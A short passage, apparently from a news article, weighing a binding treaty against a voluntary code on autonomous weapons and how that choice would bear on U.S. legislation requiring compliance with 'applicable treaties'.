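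A nonbinding text might attract more of the countries that are building these weapons, and they could agree on it sooner, but it would be easier to ignore in a war. The choice could also affect U.S. law, because Kelly's bill and the Senate's draft NDAA would require autonomous weapons to comply with "applicable treaties". These would include a binding agreement the United States had joined, but not a voluntary code.

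The experts' two years end in late 2028, around the time Americans elect Trump's successor, so the next administration may have to decide whether to accept what they write.
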